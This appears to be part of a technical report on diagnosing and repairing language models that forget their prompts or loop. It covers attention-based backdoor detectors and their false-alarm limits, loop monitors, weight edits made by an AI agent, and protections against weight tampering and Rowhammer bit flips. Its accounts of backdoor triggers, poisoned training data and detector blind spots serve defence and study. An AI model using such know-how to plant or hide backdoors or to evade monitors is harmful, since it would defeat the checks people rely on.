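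When it flags token $k$, AtPatch replaces that token's share with $Q_{ik}$, the average share at that position for clean inputs, and rescales the other shares so that they still add up to 1:

$$\alpha'_{ik} = Q_{ik}, \qquad \alpha'_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{1 - Q_{ik}}{1 - \alpha_{ik}} \quad \text{for } j \ne k$$

Weng and colleagues found that a trigger took an average of 71 percent of the attention in one image classifier. If the normal share were 5 percent, AtPatch would cut the trigger's share from 71 to 5 percent and multiply every other share by 0.95/0.29, or about 3.3, without changing the stored weights.

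In that classifier, the attack depended on attention to the trigger. When Weng and colleagues removed all attention to the trigger, only 3 of 100 successful attacks still worked, whereas removing attention to any other part of the image left 99.3 working on average. Across nine backdoored image classifiers, AtPatch cut the average attack success rate from 98.83 to 0.46 percent and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 0.1 points. In six of the harder cases, it wrongly flagged between 2.0 and 9.9 percent of clean inputs.

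The AtPatch paper tested its method on image and table classifiers and on one text classifier, where attack success fell from 97.9 to 0.7 percent. It did not test the method on a model that writes text, or on prompt forgetting or loops. False alarms could be a bigger problem in models that write text, because AtPatch checks each layer separately. If a 32-layer model had a 2 percent false-alarm rate per layer and the errors were independent, 48 percent of healthy inputs would trigger at least one needless repair.

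Damaged weights also pose a more basic problem, because AtPatch needs examples of healthy attention. A backdoored model provides them because it still behaves normally on clean inputs. But a flipped bit may affect every input, and the examples would then have to come from a trusted copy of the model, which the tester doesn't have.

*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that looks for heads with overly similar attention patterns over the prompt, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. In three backdoored versions of Llama 2, the cutoff for the most similar 1 percent of head pairs was 0.89 to 0.93 on clean prompts, depending on the model, and 0.97 to 0.99 when the trigger was present. The method marks a head as suspicious if it closely resembles another head and strongly affects the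 output. It then trains the suspicious heads to attend more like the safe ones, and retrains the model on a few clean examples.

This method works on models that write text. In Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, it cut attack success from 86–99 percent to 9–26 percent, while performance on clean prompts fell by up to 5 points. Retraining on clean examples alone left attack success at 31–69 percent, so changing the heads' attention caused much of the reduction. Jin and colleagues tested only triggered backdoors. Heads might also become unusually similar if a huge value in the residual stream made all tokens look alike. The detector could conceivably pick up that kind of damage, but no one has checked.

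Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, use a simpler test from earlier work. For a known trigger $t$ in a text of $n$ tokens, a head counts as poisoned if the share of tokens that attend to $t$ more than to anything else exceeds a threshold:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : \alpha_{it} \text{ is token } i\text{'s largest share}\,\} > \text{threshold}$$

The test works only if the user knows which token to examine. It would flag many healthy heads if applied to the first token, because that token is usually an attention sink.

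Their results also show that a model's behavior can change a lot while its attention changes little. A backdoor trigger had made Qwen3-8B refuse 42 percent of requests. After training removed the backdoor, the trigger no longer worked at all, but average attention to it had fallen only from 48 to 43 percent.

Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes another sign, a "double triangle" pattern of attention that appears when a trigger is in the prompt. The company's scanner tries to find the trigger by getting the model to reproduce memorized examples from its poisoned training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner was evaluated on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and may miss triggers that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*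 (2026) tested whether a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter would reproduce its poisoned examples, and only 1 of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor. The method also doesn't apply to hardware faults, because they leave no poisoned examples for the model to reproduce.

More general detectors flag any unusual internal activity. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), these detectors reliably caught simple triggers that the model had learned well, but the ones that compare internal vectors struggled with triggers that depended on context. The published tests of both these and the attention detectors concern backdoors, so a clean result from either kind is weak evidence that a forgetful or looping model has intact weights.

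### Monitoring the output

Loops are easier to monitor than forgetting because they are visible in the text, but catching them early without interrupting healthy answers is harder. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for this on three undamaged models, drawing ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts. They set each monitor's threshold so that at most 5 percent of healthy answers in a separate set would raise an alarm.

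One monitor measured how much of the recent text repeated earlier text. Another, called a probe, was a simple formula trained to recognize an approaching loop from the model's internal vectors. The table shows how often the first alarm came before the loop began, among the loops that raised one, and the median timing:

| Model | Random alarms | Repetition rule | Probe | Timing of repetition rule | Timing of probe |
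|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 25% | 30% | 66% | 148 tokens after | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 36% | 59% | 231 tokens after | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 20% | 26% | 192 tokens after | 108 tokens after |

The repetition rule caught at least 93 percent of loops but, as expected, gave hardly more warning than random alarms, because De Negri and colleagues count a loop as starting with the first token of its first copy, before anything has repeated. The probe's advantage depended on familiar material. On prompts from new sources, it gave early warning of only 20 percent of loops in Llama and 12 percent in Mistral.

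A loop detector can score well on common accuracy measures even if it raises the alarm late. A rule that flagged an answer only when it reached the length limit scored at least 0.998 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect, because every loop in the test ran to the limit.

When loops are rare, even a 5 percent false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. In the Apertus test, 116 of roughly 3,650 answers were loops. The probe caught essentially all of them but also flagged 5.6 percent of the healthy answers, or about 200, so more than 60 percent of its alarms were false.

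Some repetition is legitimate. De Negri and colleagues counted requested repetition, lists and code as healthy, but didn't test whether the probes can tell these apart from loops. *Circular Reasoning* avoids part of the problem by checking only for repeated statements, since calculations often need repeated digits. Its monitor adds up warning signs over time and bases its alarm threshold on the highest total seen in normal answers. *LoopGuard* likewise acts only if the repetition persists.

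An alarm doesn't show why a model is looping, and damaged weights could also distort the internal vectors that a probe reads. Alarm rates are more informative when a company runs the same model on many machines. Suppose 5 percent of answers normally raise an alarm and each machine has produced 10,000 answers to similar prompts. Two standard errors are then about 0.4 percentage points, so a machine with a 6 percent alarm rate would stand out clearly, and its weights would be the first to compare.

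## Repairing a looping model by editing its weights

Reloading a trusted copy repairs a model that loops because of a fault or an attack. It restores every weight exactly, without anyone having to find the change that did the harm. In the OLMo-1B experiment, a small trained correction made up for most of the damage from a lost weight, but reloading is faster and leaves no damage. Weight edits are for models that already looped when they were published, because there is no better copy to reload.

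### The edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small Alibaba model with an optional thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. Its documentation warns that it is prone to loops in this mode. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the model better at mathematics by changing its weights, without training it. Astra could analyze the weights in Python and test Qwen on a batch of problems or texts up to 50 times.

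Astra changed 0.016 percent of the weights. The table compares the two versions in thinking mode, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Version | MATH-500 answers that reached the limit | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 93.0% | 7.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% |
| Edited | 33.1% | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% |

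Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how the edit works. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pair giving the same reasoning in a productive version and a looping version. It ran all eight texts through Qwen and recorded the residual stream at one layer. The loop direction $u$ is the average vector for the looping texts minus the average for the productive texts, scaled to length 1. The residual stream shifts in this direction when the model loops.

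Astra then looked at what the MLPs write. Each MLP neuron $j$ has a column of weights $w_j$ in the MLP's last matrix, and the MLP adds $\sum_j h_j w_j$ to the residual stream, where $h_j$ is the neuron's activity. The product $u \cdot w_j$ measures how far the neuron pushes toward looping when it is active. Astra changed the column to

$$w_j' = w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the neuron's output along $u$. With $\alpha = 6$, a neuron that used to push by 0.1 toward looping pushes by 0.5 away from it. The neuron's output in other directions stays the same.

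Every edited column changes by a multiple of the same vector, so the change to the whole matrix is the product of two vectors, which is called a rank-1 change:

$$\Delta W = u\,v^\top, \qquad v_j = -\alpha\,(u \cdot w_j) \text{ for edited columns, } 0 \text{ for the rest}$$

At each token, the edit adds $(v \cdot h)\,u$ to the residual stream, so its strength depends on how active the edited neurons are at that token.

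Astra applied this to layers 15 and 19 and tried several strengths on practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 1$ | 33% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 2$ | 43% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 3$ | 48% |
| A random direction instead of $u$ | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, $\alpha = 6$ | 55% |

The random direction tested whether any disturbance of these layers would break the loops. It gained only a few points, so the choice of direction mattered. Each row used a fresh batch of problems, so small differences between the strengths are unreliable. The final edit changed the 64 columns in each layer that wrote most along $u$ on looping text. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit changed 131,072 weights in total.

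### Smaller edits and steering vectors

Astra found the loop direction in 15 minutes but spent about eight hours choosing the columns and the strength. Barry realized that this choice is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that ordinary software can solve. The edit should push hard on looping tokens and hardly at all on productive ones. Because the push $v \cdot h_t$ at token $t$ is linear in $v$, both requirements become simple inequalities:

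$$\min_v \sum_j |v_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot h_t \le -\delta \;\text{(looping tokens)}, \quad |v \cdot h_t| \le \varepsilon \;\text{(productive tokens)}$$

Making the sum of absolute values small tends to set most entries of $v$ to zero, so the solver picks the columns as well as the amounts. No $v$ met every requirement in practice, so Barry let the solver violate some at a cost. Keeping eight columns per layer gave these results:

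| Edit | Changed weights | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

For the last row, Barry labeled tokens in Qwen's own answers with a simple repetition detector and took the difference between the averages, so no language model had to write example texts. Both linear programs still used the two layers that Astra had picked, so they didn't replace the whole search.

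Barry also reports that a steering vector, which a program adds to the residual stream while the model runs, has the same effect without changing the stored weights. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, argue that Astra's edit is a special case of steering, with a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the model's activity. They found that Astra's invented texts gave a substantially more effective direction than Qwen's real answers. In Barry's tests, the advantage over a direction taken from real answers was only about four points.

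Editing other weights can work equally well. *A Bias in Disguise* used gradients to select sets of 140 to 139,750 weights, mostly tied to a single entry of the residual stream in each of the first three layers, and trained only those weights. With a 4,096-token limit, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 15.4 percent to between 39.0 and 45.5 percent, while training 1,398 weights at random positions gave 16.3 percent. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those residual stream entries.

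At the full 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit did better, with 52.1 percent of answers finished and correct compared with about 46 percent. Combining it with a half-strength version of the gradient edit reached 62.2 percent with half as many tokens, so Astra's edit alone had evidently left much unproductive reasoning.

### What the Qwen result leaves out

Qwen's developers leave thinking mode off by default. *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (Novaknown, 2026) reports an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44 to 52 percent on MATH-500 with thinking off, depending on how the tester counted answers. Only 6 of 2,000 answers reached the length limit before finishing. A separate replication found that Astra's edit lowered the score by 2.2 points with thinking off (uncertainty range 0.1 to 4.3).

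Takehi and colleagues correctly reply that switching thinking off raises the score without fixing the weights, but a user who wants correct answers from this model can get about the same improvement by changing that setting. The comparison also depends on the token limit. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the unedited model scored 30 percent with thinking off.

The thinking-mode baseline may also be unusually poor. Takehi and colleagues ran it at a temperature of 0.6 with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The documentation recommends a temperature of 1.0 and, for competition mathematics, a limit of 81,920 tokens. Higher temperatures tend to reduce looping.

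Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects to the suggestion that Astra repaired Qwen just by reading its weights. Astra read raw numbers unaided only in experiments on networks with 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and ran the model repeatedly. A similar repair would probably require failing prompts and a way to test each edit.

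The search did much worse with 10 or 25 test runs than with 50. About 87 percent of answers still reached the limit, and MATH-500 scores were 12.3 and 14.1 percent. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that each budget was tried only once, so it is unclear how much of the difference was luck. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Astra searched three times for a mathematics edit to the same model, and the gains on MATH-500 varied widely, at 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 percentage points. In six of 16 searches across various tasks and two model sizes, Astra kept the original weights.

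Editing a model's weights can remove an obstacle such as looping, but there is little sign that it can add an ability. Edits to Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, raised its MATH-500 score from 6.8 percent to at most 7.7 percent. In *Edits Without Abilities*, Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 edit Qwen3.5-0.8B for tasks involving images. For Arabic handwriting, which Qwen reads poorly, Claude calculated that even a perfect boost to the model's most likely token would raise the chance of the right token only from 26.9 to 30 percent.

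Their mathematics test shows that an edit can appear to fix unfinished answers and still reduce accuracy. Replies were limited to 256 tokens, and about two-thirds reached the limit. The agent made the model's replies shorter, which raised its practice score by about 4 points. On a harder test that the agent never saw, accuracy fell from 24.8 percent to 19.9 percent with one edit and 17.1 percent with another, because the shorter replies left out reasoning that the problems required.

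### Edits to four Gemma 4 models

Lazaridis and colleagues tested edits on four Gemma 4 models that loop when asked for long factual lists: E2B, E4B, 31B and the mixture-of-experts model 26B. They counted failures with the detector described earlier, which found 36 of the 44 outputs that human reviewers judged repetitive. A detector from Liquid AI's Antidoom project raised fewer false alarms but found only 26, mostly because it tends to miss lists that collapse onto one answer.

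To find candidates for editing, Lazaridis and colleagues recorded one looping answer from each model. In the three models without experts, they gave each neuron $n$ in a promising layer the score

$$\Delta_n = -\sum_p a_n(p)\,\frac{\partial \log p(t)}{\partial a_n(p)}$$

where $a_n(p)$ is the neuron's activity at position $p$ and $p(t)$ is the probability of the loop's next token. The score estimates how much $\log p(t)$ would change if the neuron wrote nothing. A negative score marks a neuron that promotes the loop. In 26B, they looked instead for experts that the model used much more often inside the loop than before it. They then tried edits on complete answers and kept the smallest that stopped most loops without clearly hurting other tests.

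The table shows how many answers looped, out of 128 to the prompts used to choose the edits and 96 to new prompts. The last column is the average over five random edits of the same kind and size.

| Model | Selected edit | Original prompts | New prompts | New prompts, random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron reversed, one amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | Three neurons zeroed | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 | 14.6 |
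| 31B | 1,062 neurons zeroed | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 | 8.6 |
| 26B | Three of 3,840 experts switched off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 | 5.6 |

On the new prompts, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 answers. The evidence is strongest for E4B, where the selected edit beat every random one by a wide margin. In 26B, switching off random experts did about as well as switching off the chosen ones, so there is no good reason to think those three experts are special.

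Four of the six new prompts were rewordings of the originals, and all the loops came from these four. The other two asked for the US states and the chemical elements, and no model looped on them before or after editing. Treating answers to the same prompt as related, Lazaridis and colleagues estimate that editing reduced looping by 8.9 percentage points overall, with a range of 1.8 to 18.0. For each model separately, the range includes zero.

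E2B also shows why editing a single neuron is rarely enough. Reversing one neuron in layer 10 removed all 13 loops on the original prompts, but on the new ones it cut them only from 6 to 4, stopping five loops and starting three others. Zeroing the three neurons that most promoted the loop left 4 of the original 13, and those answers looped on other constellations instead. Similarly, when Hennara and colleagues suppressed an unwanted token, its probability went to the next wrong token. The two-neuron edit in the table stopped more loops, but in thinking mode it reduced the number of answers that ended on their own from 44 to 33 out of 48.

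The search for responsible neurons gave unstable results when Lazaridis and colleagues repeated it on six looping answers each from E4B and 31B. The layer that most strongly supported the loop never matched the one they had edited. Even for answers to the same prompt, the top 100 neurons overlapped by only about 10 percent in E4B and 20 percent in 31B. An edit may therefore work for reasons other than the ones it was chosen for.

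They also compared editing with Antidoom's training method, which teaches a model to prefer other tokens at the point where a loop begins. On 400 prompts, the Antidoom detector found 181 loops in Qwen3.5-4B. Reversing 100 neurons lowered the count to 104, and training lowered it to zero. But 113 of the 181 answers that had looped still ran to the token limit after training. Training for too long cut accuracy on GSM8K from 88.2 to 15.4 percent. The training method produced no net reduction in loops on Gemma's E4B.

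### Answers that correct themselves forever

With longer limits, the two larger Gemma models showed another problem, which Lazaridis and colleagues call doom looping. The model keeps questioning and revising a fact without settling on an answer. In one answer, the 31B model used thousands of tokens on the title of an episode of *The Wire*, at one point writing "I am looping." The detector doesn't count this as a loop if the wording keeps changing.

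Each row below covers 48 answers to three difficult prompts in thinking mode, with limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens:

| Model | Repetition penalty | Version | Repeating at the limit | Still self-correcting at the limit | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B | None | Published | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B | None | Edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 26B | 1.15 | Published | 13 | 6 | 29 |
| 26B | 1.15 | Edited | 14 | 2 | 32 |
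| 31B | None | Published | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B | None | Edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |
| 31B | 1.15 | Published | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| 31B | 1.15 | Edited | 7 | 19 | 22 |

Without a penalty, the edits reduced repetition but also the number of finished answers. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the models can't recall the facts they need, and that stopping the repetition doesn't supply those facts.

The edit also removed some useful repetition. With the 4,000-token limit, the published 31B completed the list of 88 constellations in 5 of 8 attempts. It ended its reasoning with a check through the alphabet, writing "(none)" beside each remaining letter. The edited model did so in 1 of 8 attempts, and in the others it drifted into self-correction. Switching off the 26B model's experts that were active during self-correction caused new loops on a prompt that had worked before, perhaps because the model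 also needs them for ordinary checking.

### The cost of repetition penalties

In 26B, a repetition penalty of 1.15 increased the number of finished answers more than the edit did. The penalty needs no search for neurons and is easy to undo, so it is sensible to try first. However, it penalizes legitimate repetition as well as loops, which caused the broken code described earlier.

The standard repetition penalty divides the logit of an already used token by the penalty value if the logit is positive and multiplies it by that value if negative. Suppose a model writing a Rust program has already used the command "writeln!" and now gives it a logit of 13, while an invented command, "writable!", has a logit of 11. A penalty of 1.15 lowers the correct command's logit to 11.3, so it remains more likely. A penalty of 1.30 lowers it to 10, making the invented command more likely. These logits are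 made up, but "writable!" did appear in E4B's output at a penalty of 1.30.

The 31B model wrote clean code at all the penalties tested, probably because it favored the right commands more strongly, although Lazaridis and colleagues didn't measure this. The edited E4B also passed all 30 attempts without a penalty. The test used a single programming prompt, so a penalty of 1.15 could still cause trouble on other prompts.

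Penalties don't always stop loops, either. The Qwen experiments used a presence penalty of 1.5, which subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of any token that has already appeared, but 93 percent of answers still reached the limit.

### What the repairs show about cause

The successful edits to Qwen and Gemma mostly changed MLP neurons or experts. An edit can interrupt a loop somewhere other than where it began, so these results don't show whether attention or the MLPs started the loops. Takehi and colleagues reduced Qwen's loops by changing layers 15 and 19, while *A Bias in Disguise* reduced them mainly by changing the first three layers. All three mathematics searches by Hu and colleagues ended in layer 23.

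Hu and colleagues' main mathematics search also tried attention heads. On the same 48 problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, Astra got these results:

| Change | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Layer 15, head 7: output halved | 9 |
| Layer 15, head 7: output zeroed | 8 |
| Layer 23, head 5: output zeroed | 5 |
| Layer 23, neuron 507: "doubt" direction subtracted | 20 |
| The same neuron edit, with head 7 also zeroed | 20 |
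| Layer 23, neuron 507: random direction subtracted | 10 |
| Layer 23, neuron 507: zeroed | 4 |

The "doubt" direction separates words such as "Wait" and "Maybe" from words such as "Therefore" and "Next". Zeroing the neuron didn't help, so it probably wasn't causing the loops. It was a convenient place for Astra to steer the model away from doubt.

A different edit to head 7 was very effective, although the head looks unimportant in this table. In a search aimed at IFEval, Astra reversed and enlarged one component of what the head writes to the residual stream. This edit raised the IFEval score from 21.4 to 58.1 percent and MATH-500 accuracy from 8.4 to 21.4 percent. It changed the head's output matrix, so it did not redirect the head's own attention.

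Lazaridis and colleagues found direct signs that attention helps sustain a loop. At one point in E2B's constellation loop, the model assigned "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", a probability of 99.997 percent. Zeroing the attention output of layer 14 lowered this almost to zero. Zeroing the MLP in layer 13 lowered it to 1.7 percent, and zeroing the MLP in layer 15 lowered it to 0.2 percent. In 26B, zeroing the attention output of layer 16 cut the loop token's probability by 24 percentage points. The attention tests used loops that had already formed and removed the output of all of a layer's heads at once, so they don't show that the heads were attending to the wrong tokens.

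The best place to edit E2B was layer 10. Editing neurons in layer 15, where the loop word was easy to disrupt, only made the model settle on a different constellation. Zeroing the chosen neuron in layer 10 changed the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.01 percentage points. Lazaridis and colleagues think this small effect adds up over hundreds of tokens, so it shows up only in tests on complete answers.

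Testing whether misdirected attention starts these loops would require correcting the attention shares before the first repeat, as in the restoration tests described earlier. None of the final edits by Takehi, Hu or Lazaridis and their colleagues changed the query or key weights that determine those shares.

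## Protecting weights in files and in memory

Reloading a trusted copy repairs damaged weights only if the copy matches the published model and someone notices that the running model no longer does. Weights are copied from the publisher's server to a disk and then into memory. They can change at any of these points, and each protection covers only part of the route.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different string. In standard text encoding, "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a string that starts with 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that starts with 185f8db3. Flipping one bit in a 16-gigabyte model file would change its hash just as completely. No one knows a practical way to construct a different file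 with the same hash.

A matching hash proves that the file is the one the hash was calculated from. But an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature lets users detect this. The publisher signs the hash with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

A model usually comes as several files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends hashing each file, listing the hashes in a manifest and signing the manifest. This also protects the configuration and tokenizer files, which matters because wrong settings can make a model loop even when its weights are intact.

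Suppose a publisher signs a model and also lists its hash on the download page:

| What happened | Listed hash | Publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|
| One bit changed during the download | Fails | Fails |
| An attacker replaced the weights and the listed hash | Passes | Fails |
| An attacker did the same and also stole the private key | Passes | Passes |
| An employee altered the weights before the publisher signed them | Passes | Passes |
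| The published model is prone to loops | Passes | Passes |
| A bit flipped in memory after the check | Passes | Passes |

A valid signature therefore doesn't show that a model is sound. The Gemma 4 models that looped with Google's released weights unchanged would pass both checks. To make tampering by insiders harder, CoSAI suggests signing a model when training ends and again at publication.

Anyone can sign an altered model under their own name, so the user must also know whose signature to expect. Compressing a model by quantization changes the file, so it no longer matches the original's hash or signature. Whoever quantizes the model should sign the new file, and people who download it are trusting that person as well as the original publisher.

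### The current signing standard

The main standard built for this purpose is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented it in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, on behalf of a group that includes Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA. The signature sits in a separate file, so the method works with any model format. It also supports models of any size.

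Publishers can sign weight files with ordinary keys or with Sigstore, which issues short-lived certificates tied to the signer's identity, so attackers have no long-lived key to steal. Users can check a Sigstore signature with the free program described in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* by entering the identity they expect and the service that verifies it.

In the clearest case of adoption, NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. That autumn, the package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labeled the signing software alpha. For a model without a signature, the best substitute is a hash from a source other than the download server.

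### Checking weights while the model runs

CoSAI advises checking the signature again just before loading the model. This detects damage to the file on disk, but the running model uses a copy in memory, and the check can't detect later changes to that copy.

In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used a malicious software library to edit one matrix of a small model in graphics memory. The model then gave a different answer to the same question, although the file on disk had not changed. Their employer, the security company Stealthium, claims that its product detects such tampering by tracing each operation on the graphics card to the code that requested it. The company describes detecting the weight changes themselves as ongoing research. Eclypsium, which also sells security products, ran a demonstration with NVIDIA that Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, presents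 as an attack that traditional security controls would miss.

The simplest defense is to hash the weights in memory one block at a time and compare the results with hashes stored somewhere the attacker can't reach. If a server checks one of 1,000 blocks every second, a flipped bit goes unnoticed for about eight minutes on average. A model that writes 50 tokens a second would produce about 25,000 tokens in that time.

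Checking every weight for every token would close this gap, but it is slow. To write one token, a model has to read nearly all its weights from memory while doing relatively little arithmetic with each, so reading them again for the check can double the time. *Rotated Robustness* measured the slowdown from RADAR, an older method that stores a two-bit signature for every 512 weights. RADAR added less than 5 percent to the time needed to read a prompt, but up to 131 percent to the time per token written.

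A two-bit signature has only four possible values, so many different changes produce the same signature. In a test where the attacker knew how RADAR worked, flipping one extra bit in the same group was enough to hide a damaging flip.

RADAR's response to an error can also do harm, because it suppresses the whole group of weights instead of restoring it. With very large numbers of random flips, all 4,000 trials with RADAR failed catastrophically, compared with 38 of 4,000 without a defense. Real faults are far rarer, but the result is a good reason to reload damaged weights rather than disable them.

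*LM-Fix* (2025) checks the model's behavior instead of its weights. It runs a fixed test input, generates one token and compares a chosen layer's output with a stored reference. The check detected more than 94 percent of single-bit flips and nearly all multiple-bit flips, and slowed the model by about 1 to 7.7 percent. *LM-Fix* can also restore the damaged part over 100 times faster than reloading the whole model.

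A bit flip will go undetected if it doesn't affect how the model processes the test input, such as a flip in an expert that the input never uses. The abstract reports tests against recent attacks on language models but doesn't mention an attacker who knew the test input.

### Checks built into the chip

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes hardware that checks weights as they arrive from memory. It divides the weights into small units and stores a 36-bit check in the lowest bits of each unit's weights, where changes do the least harm. The checks depend on a secret key inside the chip and on the preceding units, so an attacker can't calculate new checks or swap one unit for another. The chip can begin computing early, but it withholds the results until a 128-bit tag confirms the whole segment.

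In simulations with 4-bit models, the checks raised perplexity by less than 0.4 percent on average. Reading all the weights of a small Qwen model took 0.41 percent longer, compared with 1.95 percent for a conventional design.

Qi and colleagues also analyzed an attacker who can see and alter everything outside the chip and adapt to earlier failures. The chip locks a key after 64 failed attempts, and they estimated that the attacker has about a $2^{-122}$ chance of getting altered weights accepted within that limit. The analysis assumes the chip is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks and authorized models that are already malicious. The chip is a design, not a commercial product.

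SILK also protects the KV cache, which weight checks don't cover. If a cached key changes, the model may lose part of its prompt even though every weight is correct. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) added checksums to the cache blocks that several requests share. A flip that happens after the check but before the graphics card reads the block still goes undetected. The maintainers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, declined the proposed patch because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

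### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that let it repair small errors. A toy version stores each bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If the original bit is 0, flips have these effects:

| Flips | Stored pattern | What the memory does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | Restores 0000 |
| 2 | 0011 | Reports an error, because 0000 and 1111 are equally close |
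| 3 | 0111 | "Repairs" it to 1111, which is wrong, and hides the error |

Graphics cards use an error-correcting code (ECC) that needs far less extra memory but has the same basic limits. It takes up 6.25 percent of the memory and slows programs by up to 10 percent, according to *GPUThor* (2026). After the GPUHammer attack, NVIDIA advised owners of its workstation and data center cards to make sure ECC was on, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

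The GPUThor attack was built to defeat ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports 387 double errors, which the memory detected but couldn't repair, and two triple errors, which it silently changed to the wrong value. A triple error in memory holding a model's weights could leave a weight wrong without warning.

The attack worked on four NVIDIA workstation cards: the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. It caused no flips on the tested cards that use HBM, a type of memory common in data centers, or on those that use several newer memory types. But *GPUThor* warns that server cards from the A100 onward rely on the same level of error correction, so a triple flip could still get through if someone found a way to cause one.

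ECC is still worth using because it corrects single bit flips and makes most others show up as errors. A crash is easier to deal with than a model that stops attending to its prompt without any visible error. However, an attacker can also exploit this by causing crashes deliberately, and on an A6000 the researchers could force a reset about every two hours.

A sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal an attack in progress. But the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the card's log of memory rows taken out of use doesn't reflect undetected triple errors.

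Errors in several bits at once also occur without an attacker. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* used neutron beams to study natural faults and found that these errors were becoming relatively more common. It proposed stronger error-correcting codes that could cut the risk of silent corruption by up to a factor of 100,000.

None of these codes stops a program with permission to write to the memory from changing a weight. The memory calculates new check bits for the new value, so the codes don't detect the change.

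### Access and attestation

NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026, and OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, relayed it to the sites in its network. NVIDIA recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU, which restricts the parts of the computer's memory a device can reach. It also recommends using data center cards for sensitive work, monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each card. ECC alone is not a complete defense, and a driver update can't fully fix the problem.

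Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* notes that the IOMMU is often off by default. Turning it on blocks most but not all versions of the GPUThor takeover. On the A6000, the researchers found 27 errors that they could exploit to control the host computer. Of these, 26 were detectable and required the IOMMU to be off, but one was silent and worked even with it on.

Giving each customer a separate graphics card is probably the most effective restriction on a shared server. GPUThor needs to run its own program on the card, and BitHydra assumes the attacker has an ordinary program running on the same server. The Next Web points out that separate cards are expensive for companies that rent out shared cards by the hour.

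Hardware attestation lets a remote user check what a machine has loaded. A protected part of the machine, called a root of trust, measures the software as it starts and signs the result with a key that never leaves the hardware. The user then compares the signed measurement with the expected one. If the measurement includes the model, a match shows that the right weights were loaded. Qi and colleagues emphasize that this doesn't guarantee the weights stay intact while the model runs, a limitation that file signatures share.

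### Spreading out the influence of large values

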